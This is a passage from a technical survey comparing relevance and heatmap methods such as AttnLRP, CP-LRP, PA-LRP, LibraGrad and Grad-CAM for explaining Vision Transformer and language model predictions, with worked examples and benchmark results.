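Achtibat and colleagues' method, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the attention weights. It divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so there is no reason to give one more relevance than the other. The Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP, also divides a product equally when the baseline is zero.

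For a head whose values are single numbers, with weights $A_i$, values $V_i$, output $O$ and relevance $R$, the rule is

$$R(A_i) = R(V_i) = \frac{A_i V_i}{2\,O}\,R.$$

The values in the example now receive relevance of 1.5 and 1, and so do the weights. With longer value vectors, the relevance of each weight is the sum of what it receives from all the entries.

The weights' relevance of 2.5 then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a linear function near the actual logits $x_i$ and assigns each logit

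$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\Big).$$

For the first logit this is $1.10 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 2.5) \approx -0.41$. The second logit is zero, so it receives no relevance and can't cause the division problem. The constant (bias) term of the linear approximation absorbs the rest, about 2.91.

The minus sign is correct. The first patch has the larger logit but the smaller value, so its match with [CLS] drew attention away from the value of 8. If its logit had been 0, both weights would have been 0.5 and the output would have been 6, so the match lowered the output by 1. The rule understates the size of this effect, partly because half of the relevance went to the values. The −0.41 then splits equally between the query of [CLS] and the key of the first patch. The first patch therefore has positive relevance for its content and a little negative relevance for attracting attention.

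| Method | First value | Second value | Queries and keys | Bias term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | −1.65 | none | 3.35 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | none | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 2.91 | 5 |

Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias term by noting that a softmax with $N$ inputs of zero still gives each a weight of $1/N$. Part of the output therefore doesn't come from the logits, so they argue that the relevance for that part shouldn't go to the logits. They count the relevance absorbed by the bias term as preserved. This is reasonable, but the queries, keys and values in the example together receive only about 2.09 of the original 5, so an AttnLRP heatmap doesn't divide the whole class score among the patches.

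For layer normalization, AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division by the spread:

$$R_i^{\text{before}} = R_i^{\text{after}}.$$

AttnLRP treats the subtraction of the mean as a linear layer and applies the epsilon rule to it. This gives practically the same result as CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues contribute a derivation of the rule from deep Taylor decomposition, using zero as the reference point.

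### Why Vision Transformers need the gamma rule

These rules aren't enough to produce a clean heatmap from a Vision Transformer, because the epsilon rule passes on the noise in a deep network's gradients. Achtibat and colleagues saw this noise in Vision Transformers but not in language models, and suspect the difference arises because text is made of discrete units.

They therefore replace the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in most linear layers of a Vision Transformer, which reduces the noise from contributions that cancel. They use $\gamma = 0.25$ for the layer that turns patches into tokens and $\gamma = 0.05$ for the linear layers outside attention. They keep the epsilon rule for the layers that compute queries, keys and values, and for the one that mixes the heads' outputs.

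The table adds methods and models to the ViT-B/16 results in the previous section. Each score is the area between the two removal curves, averaged over 3200 ImageNet photographs, and higher is better. ViT-L is a larger model than ViT-B, and the last number in each name is the patch width. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, used 2000 altered copies of each image.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
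|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues, 2021) | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B/16, adding the gamma rule to CP-LRP raises its score by 3.53 points, and switching from that combination to AttnLRP adds only 0.13 more. The rule for the ordinary linear layers therefore matters far more than the treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues accept this and recommend bypassing the softmax in Vision Transformers, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters.

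One reservation about the LRP results is that the researchers chose the rules and the values of $\gamma$ by comparing combinations in the same kind of test. The same combination performed best for all three models, but they warn that other models may need different values. A very large $\gamma$ would also bring back the positive-only rule's failure to separate classes. A value of 0.05 is far from that extreme, but the test explains only one class per image, so it can't be used to check whether maps for different classes remain distinct.

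#### Results on language models

AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP is larger on language models. On LLaMa 2 with 7 billion parameters, the area between the curves was 2.50 with AttnLRP and 1.72 with CP-LRP for classifying film reviews, and 10.93 with AttnLRP and 7.85 with CP-LRP for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

In another experiment, models answered questions about a passage, and each method was scored on how often the token it rated most relevant was part of the answer. For Mixtral 8x7b, this was 50% of the time with CP-LRP and 96% with AttnLRP. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 91% and 94%. But on Mixtral, the tokens marked by AtMan, which suppresses the attention paid to one token at a time, overlapped the answer better than those marked by AttnLRP (0.83 versus 0.72).

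Much of the improvement on Mixtral came from new rules for layers other than attention. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules one type of layer at a time, the new attention rules raised the hit rate from 50% to 70%. Rules for Mixtral's MLPs, which multiply two activations together, raised it to 78%, and rules for the layers that route each token to specialised subnetworks raised it to 96%. Ordinary Vision Transformers and Flan-T5 have neither this kind of MLP nor routing layers, which helps explain why AttnLRP gains so little there.

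### The order of multiplication

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a weakness in the equal division of products. Their example multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. A program can multiply the first two inputs first or the last two first, and the answer is the same. The relevances are not:

| How the program computes the product | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
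|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, $x_3$ receives 12 of the 24, and the product $x_1x_2$ receives the other 12, which is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. A leave-one-out test, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output, gives 24 for every input in both cases. Achtibat and colleagues also have a rule for products of any number of factors, which would give each input 8 if the program multiplied all three in one step. The explanation therefore depends on how the program groups the multiplications, even though the grouping doesn't change the function.

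To test whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention so that queries, keys and values could be multiplied in either order. They built two versions with the same weights and the same 85% accuracy on small pictures of handwritten digits. The correlation between the two versions' AttnLRP maps was 0.79, when it should have been 1. Neither map agreed with the leave-one-out scores (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with the leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so consistency alone doesn't make a map accurate.

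Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, so a program can't regroup them and the proof doesn't apply directly to ViT-B/16. However, the softmax rule has a similar problem. Adding 1 to both logits in the two-patch head doesn't change the weights or the output, but it changes the logits' relevances from −0.41 and 0 to about −0.79 and 0.38.

### CP-LRP or AttnLRP?

You and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model, which they trained to judge film reviews. They used short sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with the heatmaps. They also removed tokens cumulatively, as Achtibat and colleagues had done. "Gap" is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant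 first, and a higher value is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP tracked the leave-one-out scores much better on SST and about equally well on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the difference may be smaller on IMDB because the words of longer reviews are more closely related. They then bypassed the softmax in only some layers and found that doing so helped most in the middle and later layers.

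They blame the softmax rule partly because it rests on a linear approximation. If both logits in the two-patch head were 10, the weights would be equal and the output would be 6. AttnLRP would assign the logits relevances of −5 and 5. But setting either logit to zero would change the output by only about 2, because attention can at most shift entirely to one patch. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and removing a token is a large change.

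This seems to contradict Achtibat and colleagues' ranking because the two studies measured different things. Leave-one-out removes one token and keeps the rest. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word changes little, so both get low scores. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, which eventually deletes both words and reveals their combined effect. The table supports this explanation. On IMDB, the leave-one-out scores themselves produced less than half the gap of either LRP method, so a heatmap that matched them perfectly would do badly in the cumulative test.

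The models also differ, since AttnLRP's largest gains came on models with routing layers or MLPs that multiply activations, and BERT has neither. On models built like BERT, including the Vision Transformers, the two methods had already performed similarly. The cumulative test on BERT was also split, with AttnLRP slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB.

The study by You and colleagues tested no Vision Transformer, and masking a token may produce an input unlike the training data. For image heatmaps, though, the results from both studies favour the simpler choice, CP-LRP. With the gamma rule, it does nearly as well as AttnLRP on Achtibat and colleagues' own test, and it avoids the softmax rule. Explaining why a head attended to a patch requires AttnLRP, because only AttnLRP gives relevance to queries and keys.

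### Relevance for positions

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored the relevance of the position vectors that models such as ViT-B/16 add to their tokens. They propose positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP), which treats this addition like any other sum. If one entry of a token is 4, with 3 from the patch and 1 from the position, the patch receives three quarters of that entry's relevance and the position receives one quarter.

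Many language models instead encode positions by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. For these models, PA-LRP assigns each position half the relevance of its rotated query and half the relevance of its rotated key. This requires AttnLRP or a similar method, because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

To make a heatmap, PA-LRP sums the positive relevance of each patch's content and position. This leaves out negative relevance, which is evidence against the class, so the heatmap's values no longer add up to the class score.

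Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT, using the same kinds of masking and outline tests as Chefer and colleagues. These are the results for heatmaps of the predicted class, in percent:

| Model | Method | Lowest-ranked first (higher is better) | Highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
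| Base | PA-LRP | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| Small | PA-LRP | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
| Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| Tiny | PA-LRP | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |

PA-LRP was always better when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, it was worse on the Tiny model, and on both Tiny and Base when the heatmaps were for the correct class. Bakish and colleagues observed that positional relevance tends to cover the whole object, while AttnLRP picks out a few patches, which would explain these results. Covering the object helps separate it from the background, which improves the overlap and keeps the object intact when the background is removed first, but it doesn't help find the few patches that matter most.

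The meaning of positional relevance in a heatmap is less clear. The position vector for the top-left patch is the same in every photograph, so it contains nothing from the picture, although the network may combine it with the patch's content. Bakish and colleagues expect position to matter most for objects with a usual setting, such as boats on water, but they didn't test this.

PA-LRP's results also depend on how it collects relevance. On LLaMa 2, it scored 0.796 in a test where higher is better, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. The score fell to 0.759 when Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting the positive relevance separately in each layer, so attributing relevance to positions was not enough by itself to beat AttnLRP.

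### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of layers

For all these methods, someone has to adapt the software to each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by writing rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. Deep learning libraries record every operation in a network to compute gradients. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows that record backwards and applies the matching rule at each step.

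The library keeps only the values needed to compute the gradient. For $c = a + b$, the gradient is 1 for both terms, so the library doesn't store $a$ or $b$, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance in proportion. DynamicLRP postpones the division and goes further back until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. It then completes the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias call the placeholder for a postponed step a promise.

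DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations and no code for any particular model. Its rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for images, text and sound. On ViT-B/16, its heatmaps and AttnLRP's both scored 1.46 for the area between the removal curves, while gradient times input scored about zero. The test used 1000 images, but the paper's text and its table name different datasets. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP's software, producing 9.7 heatmaps per second compared with 6.0, but it used more memory, 1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB.

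The experiment shows that a general program can match specialised software on a Vision Transformer. The tie is weak evidence about which rules are best, because Lee and Millan Arias had tuned their rules to behave like AttnLRP's. They also skipped the softmax, so the relevance took the same route through attention as in CP-LRP. The 1.46 isn't comparable with the 6.19 in Achtibat and colleagues' test, because DynamicLRP's test replaced whole patches with blurred copies.

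### Finding components in language models

In language models, researchers also use LRP to find the internal components behind a prediction. When the small model Phi-1.5 answered that ice bears live in the Arctic, Achtibat and colleagues traced the answer to an MLP neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model answered with a candy store instead. This confirms what the neurons do, although such strong amplification might have changed the answer in any case. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tests LRP more systematically. The standard way to measure a component's effect is to replace its activation with the one from a different prompt and run the model again, which is slow when there are many components. A faster method multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP,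 replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP and holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. On 100 pairs of sentences about who gave something to whom, the gradient estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of only 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP. The difference was smaller for some other components, but because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against actual changes to the network, this is some of the strongest evidence that LRP's rules can improve on the plain gradient in a transformer.

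## Which transformer heatmaps hold up when tested?

Most scores for transformer heatmaps so far come from papers that introduce a new method, and the new method usually ranks first. Researchers with no method of their own to promote have run fewer tests. Plain Grad-CAM is at or near the top in several of these tests, but does no better than chance in others.

### Comparisons by outsiders

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 existing methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, some of which include convolutions. They used 1000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects and explained the class each network predicted. The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

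| Method | Highest point inside the box | Share of the map inside the outline | Change after a slight change to the image (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | not measured | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | not measured | 0.93 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | not measured | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
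| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | not measured |

Grad-CAM located objects best, both by how often the map's highest point fell inside the object's box and by how much of the map fell inside the object's outline. The boxes are large enough that a random point lands inside 61% of the time, so rollout's 64% is barely better than chance. The outline measure is stricter. On Swin, Grad-CAM's highest point was always inside the box, but only 51% of its map was inside the outline.

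AttnLRP's score of 0.83 may be too low. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, so strong evidence against the class was treated as strong evidence for it. This doesn't affect Grad-CAM or rollout, whose heatmaps have no negative values. Rollout's stability is also less impressive than it looks, because its map is nearly flat, and a map that never changed would get a perfect stability score.

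The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. Its main test compared heatmap values with the change in the output after altering 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image. On ViT-B/16, every method scored between −0.03 and 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the test can't distinguish between the methods. The small size of the alterations is a likely reason.

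Grad-CAM's success also depends on the network. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear operation that needs less computation. On the larger of two versions, the highest point of Grad-CAM's heatmap was inside the box only 55% of the time, less often than a random point. The methods' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35 across all pairs of networks.

Medical studies give Grad-CAM some support. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared it with gradient attention rollout, which uses gradients to weight the attention matrices before multiplying them, on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. Grad-CAM was more precise, and it worked best on DINO, a Vision Transformer pretrained without labels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found the two methods practically tied on breast MRI scans. Most class-specific maps highlighted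 the lesion in malignant cases, but their faithfulness scores differed considerably. The study didn't score the maps against radiologists' markings, and its three-class classifier was right only 57% of the time.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports the opposite. On ViT-Tiny, a small model trained to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.492, compared with 0.480 for a random map and 0.221 for rollout (lower is better). Grad-CAM used the last encoder layer. If the features came from that layer's output and the model classified from [CLS], the patch gradients were zero, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored so close to the random map. Rollout's advantage didn't carry over to MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with defects, where RISE did better than the attention methods. RISE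 runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the output.

### Conservation can fail without a visible sign

Many newer transformers merge patches in deeper layers or restrict attention to small windows. AttnLRP has no rules for some of these operations, so software falls back on ordinary gradients, which nearly vanish at normalization layers. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) tested this fallback on five such networks. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero or grew to several times the class score, but the maps still located objects well. A localization test therefore can't show whether an LRP map divides the score correctly.

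HiLRP fixes this with one rule for each of four kinds of operation that can be combined to build most attention layers. On EfficientViT, its heatmap's highest point was inside the box 97% of the time, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM. This result comes from HiLRP's inventors, who say Grad-CAM fails there because the network has no final grid of features. However, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, written by a team that included some of the same researchers, found a 7 by 7 grid. It attributes the failure to the features themselves, which vary much less from place to place than Swin's do.

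### The faithfulness coefficient

A deletion test uses only the order in which a heatmap ranks the patches. It treats a heatmap that gives two patches values of 10 and 9 the same as one that gives them 10 and 1, although the second shows a much larger difference in importance. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that accounts for the values, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo).

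The test sorts the pixels by their heatmap values and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour, leaving the others intact, and records how far the probability of the predicted class drops. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the heatmap values in group $i$ and $d_i$ the drop. With the groups in descending order of $s_i$, the coefficient compares every pair:

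$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A pair of groups counts in the heatmap's favour if the group with the higher value also causes the larger drop, and against it otherwise. Pairs whose values are further apart count more. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Here is a made-up case with three groups and two heatmaps:

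| Group | Drop in probability | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

Both heatmaps put groups 2 and 3 in the wrong order. For A, the correct pairs count 3 and 5 and the wrong one counts 2, so $F = (3 + 5 - 2)/10 = 0.6$. B makes the same mistake but gives the wrong pair more weight, so it scores $(1 + 4 - 3)/8 = 0.25$. A deletion test would give both heatmaps the same result.

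Wu and colleagues tested ten existing methods on ImageNet and averaged the results over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. AttCAT, like the two methods by Chefer and colleagues, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues, 2021) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Relevance times gradient (Chefer and colleagues, 2020) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
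| AttCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A random map scores about zero. Among the attention methods, using the gradient makes the biggest difference. With ten groups, adding the gradient to the last layer's attention raises the score from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining all the layers without the gradient gives only 0.25. Gradient-weighted attention loses nearly all of its lead with 20 groups, so the ranking depends on the number of groups.

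Under the older cumulative tests, the random map did about as well as several advanced methods and sometimes better. In one photograph of a bird, removing the top-ranked 30% of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by a good heatmap, by raw attention or at random. Wu and colleagues suspect this happens because such heavily altered images are too unfamiliar to the network.

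The shape of the holes probably matters too. The random map ranks single pixels, so removing its top tenth damages nearly every patch, whereas removing the top tenth of a patch-based heatmap clears a few patches and leaves the rest intact. Integrated Gradients also ranks single pixels. It was the best method when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first but the worst when the lowest-ranked were removed first, as one would expect if scattered holes do harm in either order. SaCo may also be unfair to such methods, because each of their pixel groups is spread over the whole image and the drops differ little.

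SaCo also ignores the size of the drops. In the example, group 2 would count against the heatmap just as much if its drop were 0.099 instead of 0.05. Because the formula uses only differences between groups, adding the same number to every pixel's relevance leaves the coefficient unchanged, so SaCo can't be used to check whether relevances add up to the class score.

### LibraGrad: correcting the gradient

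*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) argues that gradient-based heatmaps do badly on transformers because of the gradients themselves. Ali and colleagues had already shown that gradient times input doesn't conserve relevance in attention and layer normalization. Mehri and colleagues also count the biases' contributions and find the same fault wherever a network multiplies or divides two quantities that both depend on the image.

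At $x = 1$, the product $2x \times 3x$ equals 6 and its gradient is 12, so gradient times input gives 12, twice the output. The quotient $2x/3x$ equals 2/3 whatever the input, so its gradient is zero and gradient times input gives 0 instead of 2/3. LibraGrad corrects the product by halving its gradient, which gives 6, and the quotient by treating the denominator as the constant 3, which gives 2/3.

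In a Vision Transformer, LibraGrad holds the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization constant, as CP-LRP does. It also writes the smooth activation function in the MLP as its input times a factor that depends on that input, and holds the factor constant. None of this changes the network's prediction or takes extra computation.

The main difference between LibraGrad and CP-LRP is that users can put LibraGrad's corrected gradients into other methods. Mehri and colleagues measured the effect on ViT-B with 1000 ImageNet photographs, removing the highest-ranked parts of each image first. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking scored 26.5.

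| Method | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| GradCAM+, which combines layers | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| FullGrad+, which combines layers and includes biases | 44.2 | 63.1 |

AttnLRP scored 38.5, rollout 35.4 and CP-LRP 33.3. FullGrad+ is a general method that doesn't treat attention specially, but with corrected gradients it beat methods designed for transformers on most of the models tested. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need a special kind of heatmap once the gradients are corrected.

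On another model, EVA2-S, the full method scored 71.7 and ordinary FullGrad+ scored 48.0. Removing only the correction for layer normalization lowered the full method's score to 49.9, while removing only the one for smooth activations made almost no difference. Oddly, removing both the normalization and attention corrections gave 61.2, so keeping more of the corrections can lower the score.

The improvement isn't quite universal, despite the paper's claim. On a set of X-rays, the correction lowered the score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6. In a test of how well the maps match object outlines, it lowered GradCAM+'s score from 60.3 to 46.7 on one large model, DeiT3-H. The average gains across models are still large, though the method's inventors reported them.

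This means that a poor Grad-CAM map from a transformer may come from the gradients rather than from Grad-CAM's averaging. The results are less favorable for LRP. Gradient times input with the corrections should be almost the same as CP-LRP, yet it scored 38.6 against CP-LRP's 33.3, so the two implementations must differ in some detail. Both scores are also low, which suggests that making a map's values add up to the class score isn't enough for a good ranking. FullGrad+, the best map in the table, sums a separate map for every layer, so its values no longer add up to the class score.

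### Why the rankings disagree

Researchers remove a patch in different ways, and each way tests something different. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* used the deletion test on breast MRI scans to measure how much the choice of removal method matters. Lower scores on this test are better.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
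| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

When patches were blacked out, no method did much better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. When the network dropped the tokens instead, all three methods clearly did better than random. The paper emphasizes that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap ranks between the two tests, but they differ by at most 0.01, well within the margin of error. The evidence is stronger that blacking out patches hides real differences between methods.

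A black patch is still a token, and the other tokens can still attend to it. The black used here was also darker than anything in the scans, so the network was given an input unlike those it was trained on. Dropping the token avoids both problems, but it changes the attention weights on the remaining tokens. If [CLS] gives three patches weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first one is dropped, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Blurring keeps the patch's rough colour, so if a network recognises sky by its blue, blurring the sky would barely change the output, and a heatmap that correctly marks the sky would look wrong.

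The order in which patches are removed can also change which method scores better. On ImageNet, *What Helps---and What Hurts* found that its own method, BiCAM, did better than AGCAM, another CAM-style method, when the lowest-ranked patches were removed first, but slightly worse when the highest-ranked were removed first.

Part of Grad-CAM's lead over rollout seems to come from information about which class to explain, which rollout never receives. The breast MRI study removed this information from the gradient methods by taking absolute gradients and averaging the maps for all three classes. Grad-CAM's score on the token-dropping test, where lower is better, then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than rollout's 0.413. However, averaging absolute gradients may have damaged the maps in other ways as well.

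Another cause is that one name can refer to several computations, as Wall and colleagues' audit showed. The Grad-CAM that did so badly under SaCo used the last layer's attention, following Chefer and colleagues, while the one that located objects best on ViT-B/16 used normalized patch tokens. Even within *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Grad-CAM's stability score on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one program and 0.27 with another, a difference the paper attributes to the software and the choice of layer. Rollout also varies, since users can combine the attention heads by their average, minimum or maximum, as *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) notes.

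The same problem may explain the sharpest disagreement about LRP. On ViT-B, AttnLRP did far better than gradient-weighted attention in Achtibat and colleagues' test but far worse in Mehri and colleagues'. Achtibat and colleagues used the gamma rule for most linear layers, and without it CP-LRP did only about as well as gradient-weighted attention. If Mehri and colleagues used AttnLRP without the gamma rule, that would explain much of the contradiction. Wu and colleagues' near-zero score for CP-LRP probably has a similar explanation, since Ali and colleagues' original version doesn't include the gamma rule.

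Randomization tests could rule out heatmaps that ignore what a transformer has learned, but as in convolutional networks, they can't rank the methods that pass. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes pretrained Vision Transformers in such a test. It randomizes the weights of ten layers chosen at random and computes 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Raw attention and rollout would fail a test that randomizes only the final linear layer, because their formulas don't use that layer and their maps would stay exactly the same.

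### The methods side by side

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, AttnLRP took 57 and RISE took 670. The difference between Grad-CAM and AttnLRP is small enough that speed is rarely a reason to choose one over the other. Better reasons are what the heatmap values mean and how well each method has held up in tests.

| Method | What it needs | What its number means | Strongest evidence for it | Strongest evidence against it |
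|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | Activations and gradients at one chosen place | A patch's activations, weighted by average gradients | Best at locating objects on ViT-B/16 in *Does Explainability Transfer?* | No better than random on wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* |
| Raw attention | Attention in the last layer | How much [CLS] draws on a token | Beats random on breast MRI when tokens are dropped (0.407 against 0.512) | Same map for every class |
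| Rollout | Attention in all layers | Estimated flow from a patch to [CLS], ignoring its content | Deletion score of 0.221 on wafers, against 0.480 for random | Barely better than random at locating objects on ViT-B/16 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention and gradients in all layers | Estimated positive effect on the score through attention | Highest SaCo in Wu and colleagues' test | Far behind LRP with the gamma rule in Achtibat and colleagues' test |
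| CP-LRP or AttnLRP with the gamma rule | A rule for every operation and a tuned constant | Estimated share of the class score, apart from what bias terms absorb | Large lead on three Vision Transformers in Achtibat and colleagues' test | That test comes from AttnLRP's inventors, who also used it to choose the rules |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | Corrected gradients for activations and biases in every layer | Contributions added up over layers, not a share of the score | Rises from 44.2 to 63.1 on ViT-B | The scores come from LibraGrad's inventors |
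| RISE | Many runs on masked images | Average output when a pixel is visible | Beats the attention methods on MVTec AD | About 25 times slower than Grad-CAM |
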